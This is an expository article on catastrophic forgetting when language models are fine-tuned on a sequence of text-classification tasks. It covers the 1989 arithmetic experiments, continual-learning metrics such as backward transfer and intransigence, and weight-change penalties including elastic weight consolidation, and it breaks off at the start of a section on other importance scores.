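# Catastrophic forgetting in language models trained on a sequence of text-classification tasks, and the use of regularisation to limit it

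## Sequential fine-tuning and the discovery of forgetting in 1989

Catastrophic forgetting is the large loss of performance that a neural network suffers on earlier tasks when it trains on later ones. Two psychologists described it in 1989, in a network of about a hundred units that did single-digit sums. It also occurs in language models. A publisher might train a model to sort news stories by topic, then train it to judge whether reviews are favourable, and find that it now sorts news badly. Retraining on the old and new data together would repair this, but that takes a lot of computation, and the old data may no longer be available. Regularisation methods that penalise changes to the network's weights need no old data during the new training.

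### From pretraining to a text classifier

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A language model is a neural network for text, and it gets most of its ability from pretraining on books, websites and other writing. Most current models pretrain by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, write the quantity that this training tries to make small, the loss, as

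L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where T is the length of the text and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident right guess adds almost nothing to the sum and a confident wrong one adds a lot. Some older models, BERT among them, learned to fill in hidden words instead.

Fine-tuning continues a network's training on a smaller set of examples with known answers. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Each step, repeated many times in a run, changes the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight) and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The loss comes only from the current batch, so no step takes into account what the weights were doing for an earlier task.

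There are two common ways to get a class label out of a language model. The first adds a new last layer, called the head, to the rest of the network, called the backbone. The backbone turns a text into a list of numbers, called features, and the head turns these into one score per label. The model predicts the label with the highest score. With 768 features and four news topics, the head has 3,072 weights and four offsets, a tiny part of a model with a hundred million weights or more. The second way adds no layers. The prompt contains the text and a question about it, and the model writes the label as a word, such as "sport". Because the model chooses from its whole vocabulary, it can write something that is not one of the labels.

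Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. B usually starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the pretrained model. Freezing W preserves the pretrained weights, but that alone doesn't preserve performance on an earlier task. If the same B and A are trained on a second task, this training can overwrite what they stored from the first, and even a rank-8 product can alter every entry of W + BA.

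### Tasks in sequence, and two ways to test them

A task sequence is an ordered list of datasets, each with its own labels. For example, task 1 might be to classify news items by topic (world, sport, business or science), and task 2 to classify reviews by sentiment (positive or negative). Sequential fine-tuning trains one model on task 1 and then on task 2, without going back to task 1. Joint training mixes both datasets from the start, and researchers usually treat its result as the upper reference point. Chen and colleagues define the aim of both methods as a low total loss over all the tasks, but sequential fine-tuning applies gradient descent only to the current task's loss.

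What counts as forgetting depends a good deal on how the model is tested. In task-incremental learning, the model is given the task along with the text, for example that the text is a review to be labelled positive or negative, so it can have a separate head for each task. In class-incremental learning, the model is given only the text and must choose among the labels from all the tasks, so it has to infer the task as well as the answer. In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same but the kind of text changes, as when sentiment classification moves from film reviews to restaurant reviews. A model that writes its labels as words is often tested in the task-incremental setting, even when this isn't stated, because the question in the prompt identifies the task.

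A result on forgetting means little unless the reader knows which kind of test produced it, because accuracy can differ widely between them. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, split images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and trained a small network on them in order, without protection against forgetting. When the network was given the task and had separate outputs for each pair, its final accuracy averaged 84.3%. When it had to choose among all ten digits, the average was 19.9%. A network that recognised only the last two digits would score about 20%, so 19.9% amounts to complete loss of the first four tasks. Training on all five tasks together gave 99.7% and 98.2% on the same two tests. In the domain-incremental version, where every pair shared the same two outputs, the sequentially trained network averaged 60.1%,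 compared with 50% for guessing. These were small networks trained on images, so the percentages do not carry over to text.

### The addition experiments

Researchers knew before 1989 that new training would disturb old knowledge, but they expected the disturbance to be mild. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces this expectation to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones.

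Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this with arithmetic. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), who rebuilt the network in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, report that it had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each of the two digits in a sum had its own 12 input units, and the other four represented the operation. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, so 1 and 2 shared two of their three units. The network first trained on the 17 "ones" facts, 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9, until it made no errors. Then it trained only on the 17 "twos" facts.

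After one pass through the twos addition facts, the network's accuracy on the ones facts had fallen from 100% to 57%, and after two passes to 30%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this work, reports that accuracy fell to 20% within the first five passes, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. Yet the same kind of network learned addition without trouble when the problems were mixed together, so it had enough capacity for all of them.

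McCloskey and Cohen also compared the network with people. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually, whereas a network trained on a similar task forgot it abruptly, which is why its forgetting was called "catastrophic". McCloskey and Cohen tried several remedies, including changing the number of middle units, changing the learning rate and training longer on the first list, but none reduced the forgetting enough.

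Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested encoder networks, which learn to reproduce an input pattern at the output. The networks studied items one after another, as volunteers do in a memory experiment. They quickly forgot well-learned items when trained on others, and further learning often made them worse at telling studied items from new ones. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one with knowledge from before the experiment and one with added context, but none fixed both problems.

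Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the result less serious than it looked. When they repeated the addition experiment, with 16 facts in each set so that the sets did not overlap, they found the same collapse, from 16 correct answers to 8.6 after one pass and 2.8 after five. They then retrained the network on the ones together with a new set of "threes". The network relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes. Its accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. The weights had therefore kept some information about the ones even when the network could answer hardly any of them.

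Hetherington and Seidenberg also objected that children don't learn arithmetic in separate blocks. In a further simulation, they phased in new problem sets while phasing out earlier sets, and the network still answered 91% of the ones problems correctly 35 passes after it last saw one. The objection is fair, and the simulation is an early demonstration of what researchers now call replay. Replay helps less when the old data is no longer available, and Hetherington and Seidenberg acknowledged that memory experiments like Ratcliff's do present items in strict sequence. French also reports later work showing that lost knowledge does not always come back so easily.

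In the same decade, McRae and Hetherington found that if a network was first trained on a random sample from a highly structured domain, its later learning no longer caused interference. French's intuitive explanation is that a new item from such a domain resembles items the network already handles, so learning it disturbs little of what the network has learned. A pretrained language model has also been trained on a very large sample from a very regular domain, but experiments on small networks could not show whether this prevents interference when the tasks themselves differ.

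### Forgetting when the tasks do not conflict

A network can forget an old task even when the new one is compatible with it, as a model with two weights shows. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has a single example, input (1, 0) with target 1. Task B has input (1, 1) with target 0. Weights of (1, −1) satisfy both exactly.

The weights start at (0, 0), and the model trains on A first. The second input is zero, so only w₁ affects the error, and gradient descent takes the weights to (1, 0). The model then trains on B. Its output starts at w₁ + w₂ = 1, which is too high by 1. Both inputs equal 1, so the error has the same slope with respect to each weight, and both weights fall by the same amount at each step. Training stops when their sum reaches zero, at (0.5, −0.5).

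| Stage | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| After training on B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Joint training | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The model has lost half of its output on A, although B did not require this. Any pair of weights that sums to zero solves B, and gradient descent reached the pair closest to its starting point. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, work from the general result that when a linear model has more weights than a task can determine, gradient descent run to convergence ends at the solution nearest to where it began. They assume that a single set of weights solves every task, but still construct task sequences in which forgetting is as bad as it can be.

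Their analysis also shows that each round of training brings the weights closer to the joint solution, or at least leaves them no further away. In the example, the distance to (1, −1) falls from 1.41 at the start to 1 after A and 0.71 after B, even though the error on A rises in that last round. If training returns to A and then to B, the weights reach (0.75, −0.75), and every further cycle halves the remaining error on A. Repetition therefore eliminates this kind of forgetting, but it requires A's data again.

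After a single pass through two tasks, the amount a model forgets depends on the angle between their inputs. If B's input had been (0, 1), at right angles to A's, training on B would have changed only w₂ and left performance on A unchanged. If it had pointed in the same direction as A's, any weights that solved one task would have solved the other. Evron and colleagues find that forgetting after one pass is greatest at intermediate angles, such as the 45 degrees between the inputs here. These results are exact only for linear models. A deep network has a far less regular loss landscape, in which, as French notes, even a small change to the weights can destroy what the network had learned.

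Work on penalties usually defines "nearest" by one of two measures of the change in the weights. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. Penalties generally leave out the root and use the sum of squares. For example, a change of (3, 4) has an L2 norm of 5 and a sum of squares of 25.

The L1 norm adds up the absolute sizes instead, which gives 7 for the same change. Unlike the L1 norm, the sum of squares penalises a change less when it is spread across many weights. Moving one weight by 1 gives the same L1 norm, 1, as moving a hundred weights by 0.01 each, but the sums of squares are 1 and 0.01.

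Gradient descent in the example finds the solution to B with the smallest L2 distance from (1, 0). Minimising L1 distance instead would not single out one solution, because every point on the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, −1) solves B and lies at an L1 distance of exactly 1 from (1, 0). One end of that segment loses A completely, while the other keeps it intact. The size of a change, by either measure, therefore doesn't determine how much performance on an earlier task falls.

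### Stability and plasticity

Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting, but it also prevents the network from learning anything new. This conflict is called the stability–plasticity trade-off, where stability is the ability to keep what the network has learned and plasticity is the ability to learn more. Van de Ven and colleagues observe in their 2024 chapter that methods that reduce forgetting often make networks worse at learning new tasks.

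Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place catastrophic forgetting at one end of a scale and entrenchment at the other. In entrenchment, the patterns a network learns first become so fixed that it never learns later ones as well. One cause is that the curve converting a unit's input into its activity flattens near 0 and 1, where even a large error barely changes the weights. In their own earlier simulations, adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope of the curve removed the advantage of early items, and setting the constant back to zero restored it.

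The two-weight model also shows both extremes. Freezing both weights after task A keeps performance on A perfect but leaves B's output at 1 when it should be 0. Freezing neither makes performance on B perfect but makes A worse. If only w₁ is frozen, training on B changes w₂ to −1, which solves both tasks. The data for A are enough to identify which weight to freeze, because A's second input is zero and so its output doesn't depend on w₂. In a language model, the weights seldom divide so cleanly, since most of them have some effect on most texts.

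## The accuracy matrix and its summaries, from 2017

A method for limiting forgetting can fail by letting the model forget old tasks or by preventing it from learning new ones, and a single score at the end of training doesn't distinguish the two. Most papers up to 2017 nevertheless reported only the average performance across all tasks. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed testing the model after each task on held-out examples from every task in the sequence, including those still to come. With T tasks, this gives a T × T table, the accuracy matrix, in which entry a(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to i.

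Each row gives the model's accuracy on the tasks at one point in the sequence, and each column tracks its accuracy on one task. The diagonal entry a(j,j) is the accuracy on task j immediately after the model trained on it. Entries below the diagonal give the accuracy on a task after the model trained on later tasks, and entries above it give the accuracy on a task before the model trained on it.

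### Formulas for transfer, forgetting and intransigence

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato condense the matrix into three numbers. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

average accuracy = (1/T) Σ a(T,j), for j = 1 to T

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy when the model had just learned it:

backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) Σ [a(T,j) − a(j,j)], for j = 1 to T−1

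The last task drops out because no training follows it. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive value means that later tasks improved performance on earlier ones. Forward transfer uses the entries just above the diagonal:

forward transfer = (1/(T−1)) Σ [a(j−1,j) − b(j)], for j = 2 to T

Here b(j) is the accuracy on task j of a network with random weights. A pretrained language model may already do better than that, so *MedCL-Bench* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test on ten biomedical text tasks, uses the pretrained model's accuracy as b(j). All ten sequential methods in the test had negative forward transfer in all eight task orders. In the first order, the values ranged only from −22.9 to −21.5 percentage points, so this measure barely distinguished the methods. One likely reason for the negative values is that a model just trained on one task uses the wrong set of labels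 on the next.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that backward transfer ignores everything between a task's own training and the end of the sequence. Suppose accuracy on task 1 runs 70%, 80%, 60%, 50% over four tasks. Backward transfer counts a loss of 20 points, although the model was at one time 30 points better than it ended. Their forgetting measure starts from the best earlier accuracy:

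forgetting measure = (1/(T−1)) Σ [maxₗ a(l,j) − a(T,j)], for j = 1 to T−1, where l runs from 1 to T−1

Larger values of this measure mean more forgetting, so its sign is opposite to that of backward transfer. It is never smaller than the drop in accuracy measured by backward transfer, because the maximum is taken over values that include a(j,j).

Chaudhry and colleagues paired it with intransigence, a model's inability to learn a new task:

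intransigence on task k = a*(k) − a(k,k)

Here a*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained on the data of tasks 1 to k together. The measure subtracts the sequential model's accuracy on task k from a*(k). A high value means that the sequential model learned less than the data allowed, and a negative value means that it learned the task better than the reference model.

### Two learners with the same average

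The two learners in this table are invented, and all figures are percentages.

| After training on | Learner 1: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | Learner 2: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | | | 90 | | |
| Task 2 | 93 | 85 | | 89 | 60 | |
| Task 3 | 60 | 80 | 88 | 88 | 59 | 81 |

The last row averages 76.0 for both learners. Learner 1's accuracy fell from 90 to 60 on task 1 and from 85 to 80 on task 2, so its backward transfer is (−30 − 5)/2 = −17.5. Its forgetting measure is larger in magnitude, (33 + 5)/2 = 19, because its accuracy on task 1 had risen to 93 before it fell. Learner 2 lost 2 points on one of these tasks and 1 on the other. To calculate intransigence, suppose the reference model reaches accuracies of 90, 87 and 89 on the three tasks.

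| Summary | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Backward transfer | −17.5 | −1.5 |
| Forgetting measure | 19.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the diagonal | 87.7 | 77.0 |
| Mean intransigence | 1.0 | 11.7 |

Learner 2 hardly forgets because it hardly learned. It never got past 60% on task 2, where the reference model reached 87%. The mean of the diagonal, which *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) calls learning accuracy, makes this visible, and simple algebra ties it to the other two:

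average accuracy = learning accuracy + ((T−1)/T) × backward transfer

The average is 87.7 − 11.7 = 76.0 for learner 1 and 77.0 − 1.0 = 76.0 for learner 2. Learner 1 learned the tasks better but then lost more accuracy on them, so the same average can result from different combinations of learning and forgetting.

When two models have similar average accuracy, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend the one with higher backward and forward transfer. Judged on backward transfer, that is learner 2. It is a reasonable choice if many more tasks will follow, since learner 1 may keep losing what it learns, but a poor one for anyone who needs task 2 now, because learner 1 ends 21 points ahead on that task.

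Too strong a penalty on parameter change produces results like learner 2's. Chaudhry and colleagues expected a heavily regularised model to forget less but have high intransigence. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a search over penalty strengths for elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights most. Strengths of 1,000 to 100,000 did little to preserve accuracy on the old task. At 10 million, the penalty limited accuracy on the new task to at most 94%.

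The effect is much larger in *A Comparative Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation in Sequential Task Adaptation* (Abrahamyan and Kumar, 2026), which split a dataset of 150 user intents into ten tasks. With replay alone, a small feed-forward network had an average accuracy of 19.3%, and its backward transfer, averaged over the steps of the sequence, was −76.8 points. Adding distillation, a loss term that holds the model's outputs close to those of its previous version, improved backward transfer to −14.9 points but lowered average accuracy to 2.5%. The network with distillation would therefore look far better if judged by backward transfer alone.

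### Joint training and separate models as reference points

An average accuracy of 76% is close to the limit if joint training reaches 78%, but far from it if joint training reaches 95%. Zeng and colleagues report that joint training on their ten tasks averaged between 75.2% and 77.0%, and sequential fine-tuning between 19.4% and 36.2%. An L2 penalty on change since the previous task reached between 51.9% and 69.9%. Compared within each task order, the penalty closed between 51% and 88% of the gap between sequential fine-tuning and joint training.

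The other reference is a separate model for each task. Separate models can't forget, so their backward transfer is zero however badly they perform. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained such models on 20 tasks of rotated handwritten digits. After five passes through the data, the separate networks averaged 67%, while one network trained on shuffled data from all the tasks reached 89%. Each separate network had only a twentieth of the hidden units, which probably explains some of the difference. A new network could start from random weights or as a copy of the previous task's network, so the separate networks were not always independent. Comparing a(j,j) with the accuracy of a model trained only on task j shows whether the earlier tasks raised or lowered accuracy on task j.

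Joint training is not a strict upper limit, because sequential or separate training sometimes beats it. *Is Parameter Collision Hindering Continual Learning in LLMs?* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reports results for both joint and separate training of the language model T5-large. On a short text-classification benchmark, joint training averaged 80.0% and separate models 70.0%. On a 15-task benchmark, separate models did better, with 78.1% against 76.5% for joint training.

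Abrahamyan and Kumar's best feed-forward network reached 97.4% accuracy, against 87.7% for joint training. They suggest that their methods against forgetting also improve generalisation, but the joint model may simply have faced a harder test. The best network's combination of methods included a separate mask over its units for each task, and choosing the right mask at test time requires knowing the task. The joint model may have had to choose among all 150 intents without that information.

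### Task order and repeated runs

The matrix covers only one order of the tasks, and ten tasks have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Yang and colleagues' sequentially fine-tuned model averaged 18.9%, 24.9% and 41.7% in three orders of the short benchmark. Order can also change which method scores higher. In Zeng and colleagues' results, replay beat the L2 penalty in six of the eight orders, but in the eighth order the penalty scored 69.9% and replay 60.9%.

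Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, measured the effect of task order on predicting the paths of road users rather than on classifying text. They took four road layouts as tasks and trained four methods in all 24 orders, three times each, for 288 runs. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in error on the current task. Between 90% and 99% of that order effect came from which task was first, because the network could not learn the smallest task without prior training. A pretrained language model already has prior training, so the first task may matter less for text.

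Their analysis also shows how a bad start can inflate backward transfer. A model that learns its first task poorly has little accuracy to lose on that task and a lot of room to improve, so its later scores compare well with its first. Li and colleagues average backward transfer over every stage of the sequence. The first task counts as an earlier task at every stage after its own, so it gets 11/18 of the weight in the starting values.

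Random variation between runs can be as large as the differences between methods. Li and colleagues found two task orders, identical except for the last two tasks, under which the four methods ranked in reverse order on one measure of current-task error. The cause was chance variation on the first task, which the two orders shared. For current-task error and backward transfer, the best method's lead was larger than the run-to-run standard deviation in only 2 to 11 of the 24 orders, depending on the measure. For final error, it was larger in 16 or 17. Many text papers don't report enough to check this. Yang and colleagues' main comparison, for example, lists means of three runs without their spread.

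### Chance levels and unseen losses

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 50% leaves a model at chance on a task with two equally common labels, but well above chance on a task with ten, where guessing gives 10%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that a model either answers correctly without guessing or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it answers without guessing is (k·a − 1)/(k − 1). At 50% accuracy, that share is zero for two labels and 44% for ten. Even guessing is a doubtful assumption for sequentially trained classifiers, which tend to predict the labels they learned most recently and can score below chance on old tasks.

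Average accuracy gives every task the same weight, however many labels it has. Zeng and colleagues combine yes/no questions with a topic task in which an answer counts only if the whole set of topics is right. They found the topic task the most prone to forgetting, while tasks with a few fixed answers were forgotten less. Scoring may explain part of this difference, since a model that has forgotten a yes/no task but still answers yes or no will often be right by chance.

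In class-incremental tests, chance accuracy also falls as new tasks add labels. With two labels per task, a(1,1) is the accuracy when choosing between two labels, and a(5,1) is the accuracy when choosing among ten. Backward transfer therefore includes the effect of the added labels as well as any forgetting.

Changes within a task can also cancel out. If a model's score on 100 questions falls from 80 to 78, 2 answers may have become wrong, or 20 may have become wrong and 18 right. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the answers that go from right to wrong separately from those that go from wrong to right. These counts also need a correction for guessing. If two classifiers answer yes/no questions at random, each count will average 25% of the questions, even though nothing has been forgotten.

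The matrix records accuracy only at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested an image classifier after every training step as it learned 20 tasks with replay. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. When they replaced the final accuracy on each earlier task with the lowest accuracy at any step after the model had learned it, the average fell to 4.1%. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap. It also appeared with penalties on parameter change. The gap matters for a model that is used while it trains, and much less for one deployed only after training ends.

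### One name, several formulas

Papers differ on whether the first index of the matrix is the task being tested or the task just trained on. Yang and colleagues define a(i,j) as the accuracy on task i after training on task j. Their formula for average accuracy follows this order, but their formula for forgetting reverses it, so its final term, taken literally, would be the accuracy on the last task after training on an earlier one. Chaudhry and colleagues make a similar slip in the example of 70%, 80%, 60% and 50%, where their labels would denote four different tasks. The order is usually clear from the formula for average accuracy, because the index it sums over must be the task.

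Papers also differ in the sign and divisor they use. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) defines backward transfer as the drop in accuracy, so larger values mean more forgetting, and divides by T instead of T−1. Learner 1 would score +11.7 on this definition instead of −17.5. De Lange and colleagues measure forgetting from a(j,j) rather than from the maximum accuracy, which gives learner 1 a score of 17.5 instead of 19. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), the maximum includes the final accuracy, so the forgetting on a task can never be negative, even when the model has improved on it.

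Forward transfer has the widest range of meanings. Suppose learner 1 scored 55% on task 2 just before training on it and 85% just after, the pretrained model scored 50%, and a separate model trained only on task 2 reached 84%. With the pretrained model as the baseline, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula gives 55 − 50 = 5 points. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines forward transfer as a(j,j) − a(j−1,j), the gain from training on the task itself, which gives 85 − 55 = 30 points. A third definition compares the sequential model with one trained on the current task alone, which gives 85 − 84 = 1 point.

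Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their quantity is a gain in plasticity and differs from transfer to an unseen task. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* calls the same quantity adaptation gain, which is a clearer name. The gain can exceed 80 points when Kim and colleagues measure it at the model's trained head, largely because the head had no outputs for the new labels beforehand. They also show that both kinds of transfer change when they are measured with a new classifier trained on the backbone's features instead.

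*Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (Chen, 2023) proposes measuring forward transfer by how easily a new task can be learned from the features that earlier training produced, so that restrictions protecting old tasks don't lower the score. On image benchmarks, features that forgot less did better on this measure. Earlier studies that defined forward transfer in other ways had found little connection between it and forgetting.

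### Lost information or conflicting tasks

Lower accuracy on an old task doesn't always mean that the model has lost information about it. In the two-weight example, one pair of weights solved both tasks, but sometimes no single set of weights does. Guo, Li and Xue (2026), in *Score-Preserving Continual Lasso Under Task Shift*, work out the consequence for linear regression, measuring backward transfer as the reduction in squared error on earlier tasks.

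A learner with a single input of variance 1 faces two equally large tasks, with true slopes of 1 and 3. It fits each task perfectly on arrival and later settles on a slope of 2, the best single value for both. Its squared error has then risen by 1 on each task, so backward transfer is −1, even though the learner has kept everything it needed to find the best compromise. Guo and colleagues call this unavoidable loss task conflict. When the tasks are equal in size and have the same input covariance, the loss equals the mean squared distance, weighted by that covariance, between each task's best coefficients and the best shared ones.

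Text tasks can conflict in the same way. If lukewarm reviews are labelled positive in one dataset and negative in another, a model that sees only the review can't fit both. A prompt that identifies the task, or a separate head for each task, removes this conflict.

The proof covers only linear models, but the two reference points allow a rough check on a language model. The same conflicts between tasks arise in joint and sequential training, so conflict alone can't explain why a sequential model does worse than a joint one. On Yang and colleagues' 15 tasks, separate models averaged 78.1%, joint training 76.5% and sequential fine-tuning of all the weights 7.4%. Tasks can also help one another in joint training, which may offset some of the conflict. Even so, one set of weights handled all 15 tasks nearly as well as 15 separate models did, so conflict can account for very little of the sequential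 model's 69-point shortfall.

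## Penalties that protect important weights, from 2017

In sequential fine-tuning, the loss does not include the old tasks. A penalty on parameter change adds a formula that estimates how much a given change in the weights would raise the loss on those tasks. The training program derives this formula once, while the old data is still available.

### A quadratic stand-in for the old data

Suppose training on task A ends at the anchor weights θ*, and training on task B then changes them by δ. For small changes, A's loss is approximately

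L_A(θ* + δ) ≈ L_A(θ*) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of A's loss at θ*, and gᵀδ is the sum of each slope times the change in its weight. H, the Hessian, is a square table of second derivatives, which measure curvature, or how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. If training on A reached a minimum, g is zero and A's loss rises by ½ δᵀHδ. Adding this term to B's loss imitates joint training, at least near θ*, without using any of A's examples.

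In the two-weight model, task A has the input (1, 0). With half the squared error as the loss, A's curvature is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Training on B without a penalty took w₁ from 1 to 0.5, so the formula gives a rise in A's loss of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. This equals the true rise because a linear model's squared-error loss is quadratic in the weights. A deep network's loss is not quadratic, so the estimate gets worse as the weights move away from θ*.

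The estimate also depends on g being zero. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Take Only What You Need*, prove an upper bound on forgetting that keeps the slope:

forgetting ≤ ‖g‖ ‖δ‖ + (c/2) ‖δ‖²

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the change and c is the largest curvature nearby. With a slope of 1, a curvature of 1 and a change of 0.01, the slope can contribute up to 0.01 and the curvature only 0.00005. If training on the old task stopped early, or if the old ability comes from pretraining on other text, g may not be zero. A purely quadratic penalty then misses the larger part of the harm from small changes.

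### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reached a penalty of this kind from Bayes' rule. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), appeared in a journal in 2017 and is still a standard baseline. They treat the weights as unknown quantities that data makes more or less probable. For two tasks, Bayes' rule gives

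log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − constant

The term log p(B | θ) is minus B's loss. The term log p(θ | A) contains all the information about the weights in A's data, so with this term, training would no longer need that data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate p(θ | A) with a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) centred on θ*. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so this approximation gives the formula above.

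For the curvature they use the Fisher information F, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. Near a minimum it matches the curvature of the loss, and it requires only first derivatives, which training computes anyway. The loss for task B becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

In practice, EWC works as follows:

1. Train on task A and store the final weights θ*.
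2. Run examples from A through the model, compute the gradient of the log-probability of a label for each one, and square it weight by weight. The averages are the Fᵢ.
3. Discard A's data.
4. Train on task B with the penalty, which adds λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ) to the slope for each weight.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, stiffer for weights that matter more to task A. With plain gradient descent, if the learning rate times λFᵢ exceeds 2, a weight overshoots its anchor by more at every step, so the largest Fᵢ limits how large λ can be.

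*On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) shows that the derivation sets λ to the number of examples in task A when L_B is a sum over B's examples. If L_B is an average, as in most training programs, λ should be the ratio of the two dataset sizes. Researchers tune λ instead, partly because the Gaussian approximation is rough.

### What the diagonal leaves out

EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has one number per weight. The full matrix for a model with 110 million weights, about the size of BERT-base, would have some 12 quadrillion entries. The entries off the diagonal record how a change in one weight can make up for a change in another, and EWC sets them to zero.

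Keeping only the diagonal of the curvature matrix harms performance on both tasks in the two-weight model when their order is reversed. Task B, with input (1, 1) and target 0, is already solved by the starting weights (0, 0). Its full curvature matrix contains four ones, so the exact penalty is (λ/2)(w₁ + w₂)². This penalty is zero when the weights move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so training on A would end at (1, −1), which solves both tasks. The diagonal contains only two of the ones, giving a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), which penalises those opposite changes too. Training on A then ends at w₁ = 1/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 0. At λ = 1, the output is 0.5 on both tasks, halfway between the two targets.

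When A is trained first, keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix loses no information. If the model's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, because A's input for w₂ is zero. The loss for B, including the penalty, is then ½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)². Both terms are zero only at (1, −1), so EWC reaches the joint solution for any positive λ.

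### The first experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with a different fixed shuffle of the pixels but the same ten labels. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell sharply once training on the second began. A penalty of equal strength on every weight made that decline much slower, but it kept the network from learning the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the network learned three tasks in turn and stayed accurate on all of them.

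They also compared the Fisher information for pairs of tasks. When two shuffles differed only in a small square of pixels, both tasks depended on much the same weights throughout the network. When the shuffles differed almost everywhere, the tasks had little overlap in the early layers but still shared the layers near the output, so EWC had not simply given each task its own part of the network.

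A second experiment used sets of ten Atari games, which the network revisited in random order. Each game played at human level scored 1, for a maximum total of 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC, while with EWC the network learned several games. That system also had a few parameters specific to each game and replayed recent experience, so the penalty was not used on its own. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the main finding on shuffled and rotated digits and found that EWC made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

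### A third task

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested that training on a third task could use two penalties, one anchored at the weights after task A and one at the weights after task B. Huszár objected that this counts A twice, because the weights after B already reflect the penalty for A.

A model with a single weight shows the size of the error. Let the best values for tasks A, B and C be a, b and c, with equal curvature and λ = 1. The weight is a after training on A, and (a + b)/2 after B. Training on C with both penalties then gives a/2 + b/6 + c/3, so A counts three times as much as B. Huszár's version keeps one penalty, anchored at the latest weights, and adds up the Fisher information from all earlier tasks. This gives (a + b + c)/3, the same as joint training, and needs the same amount of storage however many tasks there are.

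Huszár noted that a larger λ for later tasks can partly offset the bias, so tuning λ for each task may hide it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues described their penalty as "empirically valid" in the title of a 2018 reply. Later work often uses the single penalty, called online EWC.

### Other scores of importance

The plain L2 penalty gives every weight the same importance:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (μ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

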